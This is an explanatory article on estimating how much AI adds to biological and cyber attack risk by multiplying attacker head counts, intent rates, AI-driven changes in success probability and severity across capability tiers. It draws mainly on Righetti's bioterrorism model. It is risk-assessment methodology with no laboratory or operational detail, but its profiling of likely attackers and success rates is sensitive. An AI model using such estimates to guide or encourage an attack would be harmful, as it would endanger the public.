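# Weighting AI uplift by the number of attackers at each capability tier

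## What the calculation multiplies and why it is made

Weighting AI uplift by the number of attackers estimates how much additional harm AI could cause by helping attackers. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using AI. Analysts first sort potential attackers into capability tiers with similar skills and resources, such as novices, trained biologists and state programmes. For each tier, they estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much AI would change their chance of success, and how much harm a successful attack would do. They multiply the three estimates for each tier and add the results. Most published work of this kind concerns biological weapons, and some concerns cyberattacks.

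The method exists because tests of how much AI helps people do not measure how much it adds to the danger of an attack. Several AI companies test whether their models help people with biological tasks, sometimes in trials that compare people working with the model to people working without it. If a trial finds that AI helps novices far more than experts, that does not show that the new danger comes from novices. The trial does not measure how many novices would want to attack anyone, how far they would still be from succeeding with AI's help, or how much harm their attacks would do compared with an expert's.

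Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asks how much more likely a major epidemic becomes if a study finds that AI enables 10% more science graduates to complete a demanding virology task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, identifies this step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main evidence gap for biological and chemical weapons. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly lets novices do what they could not before.

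A more practical reason for wanting a number is that it can be compared with a limit on harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points to aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on harm. Numbers also help experts who disagree find out whether they differ over the number of attackers or the attackers' skill.

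### One tier, then all of them

For one tier over one year, the calculation is:

*expected harm = number of people × intent rate × success probability × severity*

The intent rate is the share of people in the tier who would begin a serious attempt that year, so multiplying the first two factors gives the number of motivated actors. The success probability is the chance that someone who makes a serious attempt completes every step. Severity is the harm a successful attack causes, usually in deaths. Each factor applies only to the people left after the previous one, so the success probability has to describe the people who would try. They might differ a lot from the average member of the tier in competence or patience.

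A hypothetical tier of one million people with an intent rate of 1 in 100,000 contains 10 motivated actors. If each has a 1% chance of success per year, the tier produces 0.1 expected successes a year, and if a success kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years. In roughly nine years out of ten nobody would die, and in the remaining year about 1,000 people would.

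Analysts run the calculation for every tier and add up the results, once with AI and once without. The added harm is the first total minus the second. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction with attack pathways instead of tiers, where a pathway specifies the kind of attack as well as the attacker. The paper's three terms are attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and harm per success.

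Murray and colleagues further split the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each actor makes. AI could change these for different reasons, since bigger rewards draw in new attackers, while faster work lets existing ones attack more often. The split matters a great deal in cybercrime, because one group can launch many attacks in a year. A serious biological attempt probably takes months, so the number of actors is close to the number of attempts in that case.

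The subtraction also depends on what "without AI" means, which analysts define differently. Murray and colleagues take it to mean an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A company deciding whether to release a new model might prefer to compare it with the models attackers can already get, which would usually make the added harm from the release look smaller. None of these baselines is wrong, but estimates that use different ones measure different things.

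### When the short form is enough

People often state the calculation more briefly:

*added harm = motivated actors × change in success probability × severity*

This follows from the full version only if AI changes neither the number of motivated actors nor the severity. Those two factors are then the same on both sides of the subtraction, and only the success probability can differ.

In an example with invented numbers, AI raises the success probability of 10,000 motivated novices from 0.01% to 0.1%. Expected successes rise from 1 to 10 a year, so the short form gives 9 additional successes. If AI also doubles the number of novices who try, the total with AI becomes 20 and the addition becomes 19, more than twice what the short form gives. If AI also made each success 50% more harmful, the added harm would be 29 units, where one unit is the harm from one unaided success. Modest changes in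 the factors that the short form leaves out can therefore matter more than the change in success probability, which is the factor that the trials measure.

Intent may not stay fixed. Righetti notes that AI could lower the financial barrier, raise attackers' motivation or make the idea of bioterrorism more salient, and his own AI scenario doubles the intent rate for the two less-trained tiers. The effect on severity depends largely on the kind of AI. General-purpose chatbots mostly make information easier to get and use, whereas specialised biological design tools might change how much damage an attack does.

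The cyber evidence gives the short form little support either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios in which AI could change the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success probability and the damage per success. None of these four factors was the main driver across the nine scenarios. Two scenarios showed less risk with the AI of late 2025 than without it, partly because the estimators expected the tools to hinder skilled attackers. Most of the estimates came from language models playing security experts, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, so they are weak evidence about cybercrime and weaker evidence about biology. Still, anyone who uses the short form is making an assumption about attackers' behaviour and ought to state it.

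### Tenfold for novices, twofold for experts

Another invented example compares the same 10,000 novices, with AI changing only their success probability, with 100 motivated experts whose success probability rises from 20% to 40%. Relative uplift, which is the success probability with AI divided by the success probability without it, is tenfold for the novices and twofold for the experts. Yet the novices add 9 expected successes a year and the experts add 20.

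The absolute uplift, the difference between the two probabilities in percentage points, determines this. It is 0.09 points for a novice and 20 points for an expert. When the starting probability is tiny, the ratio can be enormous even though almost everyone who tries still fails.

Relative uplift is still informative once somebody has estimated a tier's baseline, which is its expected harm without AI. If intent and severity stay fixed, the tier's added harm equals that baseline multiplied by the relative uplift minus one. For the novices that is 1 × (10 − 1) = 9, and for the experts it is 20 × (2 − 1) = 20. Without the baseline, a headline that AI makes novices "ten times more likely to succeed" is close to meaningless. Murray and colleagues report what they call efficacy uplift as a ratio of this kind and changes in the volume of attacks as a second ratio, and readers need the baseline to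 interpret either one.

The condition for novices to overtake experts follows directly. Under the short form, the larger tier adds more harm when

*(novices ÷ experts) > (experts' absolute uplift ÷ novices' absolute uplift) × (experts' severity ÷ novices' severity)*

where "novices" and "experts" on the left mean motivated actors. In words, the larger tier leads when its advantage in numbers exceeds its combined disadvantage in absolute uplift and severity. In the example the novices outnumber the experts 100 to 1, but an expert gains about 222 times as many percentage points, so the experts lead. With equal severity the two tiers break even at roughly 22,200 motivated novices. If an expert's success did ten times as much harm as a novice's, break-even would move to about 222,000.

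An analyst whose estimate of the number of motivated novices could be off by a factor of three cannot tell which tier would add the most successes. With 30,000 motivated novices, the novice tier would add 27 successes a year, more than any other tier.

### Three questions with different answers

"Which attackers should we worry about?" can mean at least three things: which tier gains most from AI, which is most dangerous, or which adds most harm because of AI. The table adds five state programmes to the invented example. Each starts with a high chance of success and would do twenty times as much harm.

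| Tier | Motivated actors | Success probability, without → with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Severity | Expected harm, without → with AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 10× | 0.09 points | 1 | 1 → 10 | 9 |
| Experts | 100 | 20% → 40% | 2× | 20 points | 1 | 20 → 40 | 20 |
| State programmes | 5 | 80% → 82% | 1.025× | 2 points | 20 | 80 → 82 | 2 |

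The novices gain the most from AI in relative terms, while the experts gain the most in percentage points. The state programmes are the most dangerous, with or without AI, because they account for most of the total expected harm. AI adds the most harm by helping the experts. A government planning general defences against biological attack would look first at the total, whereas a company deciding how to restrict a model would look at the added harm. Calling a tier "dominant" is therefore ambiguous unless the quantity is stated.

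A real estimate for cyberattacks shows a similar pattern. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from AI at about $67.9 billion a year. They attribute about 73% of it to commodity attacks such as phishing, email fraud and off-the-shelf malware, which contribute least to worries about elite capability. The result is less solid than it looks, because they fitted their baseline to an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses. They describe the dominance of the low tiers as "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

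### Where the method comes from

The multiplication is much older than the worry about AI. In the 1970s, analysts of nuclear power plants developed probabilistic risk assessment, which works through the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defined risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in a TU Delft engineering textbook, explains that expected damage, the probability of each scenario times its consequence, is one of several measures that analysts can draw from such a set. By this measure, a certain loss of 1,000 lives a year and a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million are the same risk, which not everyone will accept.

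Analysts later extended the method to terrorism, and Righetti lists applications to aircraft bombs, nuclear terrorism and research on dangerous pathogens. Specialists have argued at length about whether it suits terrorism. Reactor components have failure records, but terrorist attacks are so rare that there is little past data to check a forecast against. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, for instance, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. In biology, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson used a simple chain of steps in 2020 to ask which kinds of attacker deserve the most concern.

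In an early application to AI, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) paired each scenario without AI with a copy in which the attacker has AI, and held that AI could raise the probability, the consequence or both. Walsh's worked example used an OpenAI experiment in which 50 participants had a chatbot and the internet and another 50 had only the internet. Experts had scored their written answers to five planning tasks. Walsh used those scores as stand-ins for the chance of completing each step, and his simulation gave an overall success probability of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. He set the consequence at a notional 100,000 deaths, so expected deaths rose from 500 to 1,700.

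That example is now mainly of historical interest. A good written plan is still far from a completed attack, OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between its two groups, and the chatbots of that time were much less capable than current ones. The example also leaves out the number of attackers. Its figure of 1,200 additional deaths is for a single scenario, so it can't be used to determine which tier matters most.

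Righetti supplied the missing part in 2025 by estimating head counts and intent rates for three tiers defined by education. Anterola and colleagues are more cautious. They give illustrative values for every term in the calculation for cyberattacks, but for biology they develop only the success probability. They give no values there for the number of attempts or the harm per success, and they judge the evidence too thin to support a quantitative threshold.

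## Counting the people in each tier who would try

Records of degrees and incomes are enough to estimate the number of people in a tier to within about a factor of ten. The intent rate, the share of those people who would try to cause an epidemic, is much harder to estimate. Hardly anyone is known to have tried, and serious estimates differ by more than a hundredfold.

### Choosing the tiers

Analysts can sort potential attackers by education, by money, or by kind of actor (individual, group or state). Ideally, everyone in a tier would have a similar chance of success, because analysts assign one probability to the whole tier. The tier's members would also have been counted already. It is hard to meet both criteria, because persistence and practical talent may predict success better than a degree does, but no government publishes counts of people with those traits.

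Righetti sorts people by education, partly because writers on bioweapons have long argued about expertise and partly because there are good data on degrees. His three tiers are people with a PhD in wet-lab (laboratory bench) biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else of working age. He leaves out anyone who could not afford an attempt.

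He also classifies actors more broadly, from individuals without advanced training, through highly skilled individuals and two grades of group, to a world-class team that might spend up to $10 billion and probably has state backing. His estimate covers only the individuals, meaning one to five people acting on their own initiative. It excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed to make biological weapons and turned to sarin gas, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

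Past plots and attacks suggest that organised groups are a large omission from Righetti's estimate. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises a database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, of 593 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state actors between 1990 and 2024. Formal groups account for 64.4% of the events and individuals for 14.2%. More than three-quarters of the events involved chemical agents, so the split could look different for biology alone. The database also excludes states by design. Righetti accepts that his result is closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. His figures can rank individuals by education, but they can't show that individuals matter more than groups or states.

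A rate per million people means little for groups and states, so an analyst would instead list the organisations that might have the capacity for an attack and estimate how likely each one is to attempt it in a given year. If the list has five state programmes, misjudging one government affects a fifth of the tier.

### From degree records to head counts

Righetti starts with the United States, where the data are best, and scales up to the world. The table shows his steps, with the products recalculated from his rounded inputs.

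| Step | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelor's degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could afford an attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total relative to the US | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | about 90,000 | about 23 million | about 190 million |
| Righetti's estimate (90% interval) | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |

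The working-age population contains up to 45 yearly cohorts. Fewer people took these degrees a generation ago, so the effective number is 29 for the PhDs and 28 for the STEM graduates. Skills also fade, and some of today's techniques did not exist when the older biologists trained. Adjusting for this as well reduces the effective number to 16 for the PhDs and 25 for the STEM graduates.

The wealth filter accounts for graduates being richer than average and for terrorists tending to be young, and so poorer. Righetti gives their youth only partial weight because the best-known educated loners were middle-aged. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, was 55 at the time.

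The last step is to scale the American total up to the world. Proxies such as research spending, universities and high-income populations mostly suggest a world total between two and seven times the American one. Scaling by population would greatly overstate the total, because the United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people but a much larger share of those with both scientific training and money. Righetti then compared his results with private estimates and raised his estimate of the number of PhDs from about 100,000 to 150,000.

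There are roughly 130 STEM graduates for every biology PhD, and ten other people for every STEM graduate. These counts are rough, but they are the most reliable numbers in the calculation.

However, not all degree-holders have the necessary skills. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist, estimated that American universities produce at least 500 PhDs a year with the relevant skills, compared with Righetti's estimate of about 3,000. Righetti attributes the difference to Esvelt's stricter threshold, and prefers to count more people and assign them a lower success probability. Either approach works if the analyst uses it consistently. Combining the larger count with the smaller group's success probability would inflate the estimate for the tier about sixfold.

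Specialists who try to count capable people directly disagree far more. Olvera reports two such estimates for the United States in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, began with about 100,000 academic biologists and filtered them by skill and equipment until 6,000 to 10,000 remained. Including the private sector could raise that up to threefold. Michael Montague began with 400,000 to 700,000 people, applied harsher filters, and ended with 40 to 70. Righetti's figures imply about 22,000 capable biology PhDs worldwide. Dividing by his multiplier of 3.5 gives about 6,000 Americans, close to Sharkey's estimate and about a hundred times Montague's. Montague began with a larger population than Sharkey, so the gap between them comes from their views of how hard the work is and who could do it unobserved. It therefore belongs with the success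 probability in the calculation.

### What counts as trying

Righetti counts only people who put in at least a month of serious, sustained effort to cause an epidemic. This excludes many who might tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague, since fewer people would press a button to start one, and fewer still would do any work towards it.

The number of motivated actors depends heavily on how long someone must work before the attempt counts as serious. He assumes that of those who work for a month, 32% would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. An analyst who required a full year of work would therefore find about a twelfth as many motivated actors as one who required a month. The success probability would have to rise to match, because it would no longer include the people who gave up sooner.

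### Four ways to guess the intent rate

Nobody can observe the intent rate for epidemic terrorism, so Righetti uses rates from reference classes, sets of past events that resemble it in some way. He expresses them per million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year).

| Reference class | Attempts per million person-years | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Known plots with biological and similar weapons | about 0.01 | Central evidence |
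| Plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 (0.0025 in his appendix) | Central evidence |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |
| Survey answers about biology PhDs | 1 to 100 | Upper bound |

The figure from known plots rests on very few cases. Righetti finds 13 people or groups in START's database who pursued biological agents other than toxins (poisons that organisms produce) between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education he could find had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years is about 0.01 per million per year. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who compiled a second set of cases for him, looked instead for actors who would plausibly have sought an epidemic agent if one had been within reach, and found about two.

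In his main text, Righetti uses two cases in 30 years and again reports 0.01. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, so two cases would give about 0.003. Hadshar's cases are also an awkward basis for estimating a rate for people who act alone, because her one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, is an organisation, as are possible ones such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

The assassination figure has a bigger problem, which looks like an arithmetic slip. Righetti reasons that serious attempts at epidemic terrorism worldwide might be about as common, per person, as plots by Americans to kill their president. He counts 32 such plots since the Second World War and, in the main text, divides them by 400 million person-years to get about 0.1 per million. But an average of 175 million adults over nearly eighty years comes to about 14 billion person-years, so the rate is one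 plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. His appendix has that lower figure.

Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts with people who hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that could, in an extreme form, justify causing an epidemic. He estimates that there are about 450,000 of them in the United States, based largely on the relative sizes of online communities. He then discounts for how rarely people act violently on extreme beliefs and for how few of those who do would choose a pandemic. The median result is one attempt by an American adult every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million. Many people on online forums don't mean what they write, which could inflate the estimate, but the method also misses anyone without an ideology, and Righetti expects the estimate to be too low.

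In the survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated what share of people in each tier would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The typical answer for biology PhDs was about 1 in 100,000. Two respondents gave figures as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 biologists a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. Probabilities this small are also hard to think about, and people who feel that something is "very unlikely" may write down 1 in 10,000 without working out how many attackers that implies.

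### The rates Righetti chose

His final rates are 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The 90% intervals for the first two extend tenfold in each direction. Multiplying each rate by the number of people in its tier gives the number of motivated actors per year. The last column repeats the calculation using the overall best guess from his appendix, 0.001 per million, for every tier.

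| Tier | People | Chosen rate per million | Motivated actors per year | At 0.001 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.00015 |
| STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 |

At the chosen rates, PhD biologists as a group begin one serious attempt every 22 years, and STEM graduates begin one about every 20 months. At the appendix rate, STEM graduates make one attempt every 50 years. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, because the 0.03 he uses for STEM graduates is above the appendix's 90% interval (0.0002 to 0.02).

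The chosen rates also look high next to those of other kinds of violence. Public mass shootings in the United States have occurred at about 0.015 per million adults per year, and Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer. Yet his rate for STEM graduates is twice the mass-shooting rate, and his rate for biologists is twenty times it. The comparison isn't quite fair because he counts people who start a project, most of whom give up, while the shootings are completed crimes. Even so, the chosen rates make sense only if many people start projects that nobody hears about.

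Righetti gives the experts the highest rate for reasons that came up repeatedly in his interviews. A biologist is more likely to think of the option, and Ivins is a precedent of sorts. Experts also have more to gain from trying, since someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months has more reason to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year.

The evidence for this is thin. According to Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, START researchers compared American violent extremists with people who had pursued or used chemical or biological weapons, and found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist pursues such weapons. This doesn't refute Righetti, because the study was exploratory and covered people who were already extremists and weapons that are mostly much simpler than a virus. Binder's review of the START data gives Righetti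 some support. Binder found that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that the rare cases of sophisticated biological work are crimes that involved insiders.

A higher rate for experts seems reasonable, but the record doesn't establish that it is ten times the STEM graduates' rate and thirty times everyone else's. With equal rates, the least-trained tier would contain over 1,300 times as many motivated actors as the PhD tier, but with Righetti's rates it contains about 44 times as many. The experts' higher rate is then multiplied by their higher chance of success.

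### What a handful of events can establish

Statistics can at least say which rates a short record excludes. Suppose that attempts occur independently and at a steady average of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So a record with no events in T years still allows, with 95% confidence, a rate as high as

*λ = 3/T*

START's database spans 35 years. If it contained no attempts of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as 0.086 a year, or one every 12 years. Finding none would therefore rule out frequent attempts but not the "once-in-a-generation" ones that several of Righetti's interviewees thought plausible.

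A record of only two events still leaves a wide range of possible rates. The 95% confidence interval for the true average over the same period runs from 0.24 to 7.2 events. If the average were 0.24, two or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.2, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Chance alone could therefore make the observed rate about eight times too high or nearly four times too low.

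For Righetti's two cases among 20 million STEM graduates over 30 years, the interval is 0.0004 to 0.012 per million person-years. His chosen rate of 0.03 is above that range. At that rate, we would expect 18 serious attempts over the 30 years, so the public record would have to be missing about 16.

### Missing cases, waves and copycats

The record could well be missing that many. Righetti's example is ricin, a plant toxin. Public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him firmly that the true number of people with such intentions is above ten a year, which would be over thirty times the public figure. American local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop, and some agencies prefer to keep such cases quiet. A person who works alone for a month and gives up may never be noticed. START's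 researchers use only public sources and do not interview investigators.

An under-reporting factor of ten would raise 0.003 per million to Righetti's 0.03, and the ricin example suggests that ten is not absurd. But that example rests on some experts' impressions of a different and much simpler weapon. Agencies with access to classified cases could probably estimate the factor for biological plots better than academics can.

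The databases can also overcount. START describes earlier datasets of this kind as generally too inclusive, because their compilers made little effort to check whether the events had happened. The count also depends on which criminals are included. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*, describes a separate database for criminals without an ideology, some of whom meant to harm the general public. Estimating intent from the ideological cases alone leaves these people out, but including all the criminals brings in many who wanted to harm one particular person.

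The intervals above are also valid only if attempts are independent, and they aren't. Binder finds three periods with unusually many attacks, each traceable to a single organisation: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by one group. Counting those events as independent would give a tight 95% interval of about 14 to 33. But if they all followed from one group's decision to act, they are a single observation, and the interval is 0.03 to 5.6.

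Lone attackers may be influenced by the same news as organised groups. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people without links to any group carried out half of them. Some studies suggest that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads others to imitate them. But COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda, even though it showed how much harm a virus can do.

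A long-run average can therefore mislead about any particular year. If most attempts come in bursts, a typical year has fewer attempts than the average, and the years after a widely reported attack could have many more. Analysts who want a figure for next year have to judge whether a burst has begun.

### Why biological attacks are rare

Some people think attacks have been rare because very few people want this kind of weapon. If so, AI could raise the success probability and leave the intent rate roughly where it is. Others think the difficulty has deterred people who would otherwise try, and whom no database could have recorded. In that case, making attacks easier would raise the intent rate too, and past data understate the danger.

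Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity practitioners, argues mostly for the first view, although she also thinks the weapons are hard to make. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, and cannot protect his own side without revealing the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those attacks easier as well, so she doubts it has changed the comparison much yet.

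Righetti also notes that most terrorists care more about drawing attention to a cause than about killing as many people as possible, and that al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti adds that al-Qaeda's leaders at first thought even the September 11 plan was too large and complex.

These arguments are stronger for people with political goals than for someone who hates humanity in general, since he doesn't need to aim the weapon. Righetti's sources point out that loners have fewer friends and allies to protect, and that novelty might attract a person who wants to shock. They say Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to people he associated with modern technology, might have pursued a virus if modern biology had been accessible to them. Righetti also notes that many people attribute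 the absence of successful terrorist attacks with infectious pathogens to the difficulty of carrying them out.

Attempts would be rare whether few people wanted to make them or many did but were deterred by the difficulty. Periods in which the means became easier to obtain would provide better evidence. Binder finds that ideologically motivated events of all these kinds have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Over the same decades, scientific information became far easier to find. If a lack of information had been holding many people back, some of them should arguably have tried by now, even if their plots failed. But counter-terrorism policing also grew after 2001, and building a virus may still be so hard that better access to information made no difference to anyone's plans.

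Insurgents are a partial counterexample. At least 43% of the attacks in START's database took place amid an active insurgency, and Binder describes chemical weapons use by insurgent groups as recurrent and increasingly sophisticated over the past 40 years. These groups had resources and a military use for the weapons. Intent therefore seems to respond to opportunity, at least among organisations and for weapons they can aim at an enemy.

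Mass shootings give some idea of how many individuals want to kill strangers when the means are easy. Counting private as well as public shootings, the American rate is about 0.08 per million adults a year, and the rate elsewhere is several times lower. Few of these killers would want millions of deaths, so the rate of people starting a virus project should be well below that even if the work were simple. A very large number of hidden attackers therefore seems unlikely, but a tenfold rise from the lowest estimates is still quite possible.

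Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. Such plots might also help with this dispute. If most people who considered a biological weapon gave up because they couldn't make it work, AI could bring some of them back, whereas people who turned to explosives because explosives suited them better would probably stay with them.

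### The apocalyptic residual

One argument for concern does not rely on the historical record. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world where physics lets anyone make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that cities would not survive for long, because some people would use the bomb out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. He thinks a large enough population would almost certainly include such people, and that many more of them would think of the act once somebody had done it.

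The reasoning has a simple form. If each of N people independently has a probability q of making an attempt in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − q)^N*

This approaches certainty as N grows, for any q above zero. But N is finite, at 150,000, 20 million or 200 million, so the result depends on whether q is large or small compared with 1/N.

| q per year | 150,000 people | 20 million people | 200 million people |
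|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per million | 4.4% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.03 per million | 0.4% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 per million | 0.15% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.001 per million | 0.015% | 2% | 18% |

Every value of q in the table appears in Righetti's work as a best estimate for some group. For the 20 million STEM graduates, the chance of an attempt in a given year ranges from 2% to near certainty, depending on which value is used.

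In a talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom put the claim more strongly, saying that any population of a million people will always contain some who would choose to use such power. For a million people to contain at least one with 95% probability, q would have to be about 3 per million, which is ten times Righetti's yearly rate for biologists and a hundred times his rate for STEM graduates. The figures aren't quite comparable, because Bostrom means people who would ever destroy a city if it took an afternoon in the kitchen, while Righetti counts people who begin a demanding project in a particular year. At Righetti's STEM rate of 0.03 per million a year, a million people observed for 50 years would produce at least one attempt with a probability of 78%. Bostrom's claim is thus less extravagant than it first appears, but it is still an assumption about q, which he presents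 as plausible but doesn't measure.

He also requires the residual to overlap with the people who have the means, and the overlap depends on how hard the task is. The formula gives only the chance that somebody tries and doesn't distinguish one attempt from fifty, so the calculation of expected harm uses N × q, the expected number of attempts. For Righetti's largest tier, which has 200 million people, N × q is two attempts a year at the rate he chose and one every five years at the rate in his appendix.

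## Estimating how much AI changes the chance of success

A serious attempt fails if any necessary step fails. Analysts therefore split the success probability into steps, and estimate the chance of each step for people who have completed all the earlier ones. With four steps, the calculation is:

*success probability = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given 1) × P(step 3 given 1 and 2) × P(step 4 given 1, 2 and 3)*

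The equation is true however the analyst divides the attempt into steps. Mistakes usually come from neglecting the word "given". People who have completed the first step tend to be more capable than the average member of their tier, so they are more likely to complete the second. An estimate that ignores this can be wrong by more than tenfold.

### Four steps for a novice and an expert

Suppose for now that everyone in a tier is equally able. A novice has a 0.3 chance of completing each of four steps, and AI raises it to 0.6. An expert has a 0.9 chance at each step, and AI raises it to 0.95.

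| | Each step, without → with AI | All four steps, without → with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.8% → 13% | 16× | 12 points |
| Expert | 0.9 → 0.95 | 66% → 81% | 1.24× | 16 points |

AI doubles the novice's chance of success at each of the four steps, which multiplies the overall chance by 16. It raises the expert's chance at each step by only about an eighteenth, which compounds to a 24% increase over four steps. The expert still gains more percentage points, because 24% of the expert's high starting chance is more than the novice's entire chance of success with AI.

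The novice's sixteenfold gain requires AI to help at every step. If AI doubled the chance at one step and did nothing for the other three, overall success would rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. Even if AI made that step certain, overall success would reach only 2.7%. Help with a single step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 3.3 in this case, which is one divided by the step's starting probability. A test of one step, such as writing a plan, can therefore imply only a fairly small proportional gain in overall success, unless the step was nearly impossible to begin with.

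### The error from multiplying averages

Members of a real tier differ in skill, so multiplying the tier's average pass rates for each step can underestimate its chance of success. Suppose that 10% of a tier's members are skilled and pass each of four steps with probability 0.9, while the other 90% pass each step with probability 0.1. The average pass rate for each step is 18%, and raising this to the fourth power gives a 0.1% chance of success. But the skilled members, a tenth of the tier, succeed 66% of the time, so the tier's true success rate is about 6.6%, roughly sixty times higher.

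| Step | Average chance over the whole tier | Skilled share of those who reach the step | Chance among those who reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 18% | 90% | 82% |
| 4 | 18% | 99% | 89% |
| All four | 0.1% | | 6.6% |

Each step filters out unskilled people, so by the third step nearly everyone left is skilled. An analyst who asks specialists what share of science graduates could do each step, and then multiplies the answers, will unknowingly underestimate the share who could do them all.

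Using the conditional figures in the last column corrects the estimate without AI, but those figures change once AI is involved. Suppose AI raises the unskilled members' chance at step 1 from 0.1 to 0.5 and does nothing else. The share of the tier that passes step 1 triples, from 18% to 54%, but overall success barely moves from 6.6%, because most of the extra people who pass step 1 fail soon afterwards. The chance of passing step 2, among those who reach it, falls from 50% to 23%. An analyst who kept the old figures for the later steps would wrongly estimate that overall success also triples, to about 20%.

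### Righetti's laboratory and operational rates

Righetti divides success into two parts. Laboratory success means the actor could make a known virus if he had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. Operational success means he would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection by the police.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelor's degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
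| Laboratory success (90% interval) | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success, given laboratory success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Product | 13% | 0.26% | 0.013% |

The laboratory rates are judgements from conflicting evidence. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. The forecasting survey that Righetti ran with Williams and colleagues implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs, though individual answers ranged over several orders of magnitude. As a rough check, he also used error rates from other technical work. For example, a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% error rate at each, as in surgery, succeeds 65% of the time. He points out that this is probably too low, because a surgeon who has got ten operations right is likely to be a good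 one, with a better than average chance of getting the eleventh right.

He makes the same correction to operational success. His evidence suggested that about 20% of novices in general would succeed operationally. But only novices who could already do the laboratory work matter here, and they are probably unusually capable or persistent, so he uses his judgement to raise the figure. He notes that no adjustment would be needed if laboratory success were mostly luck.

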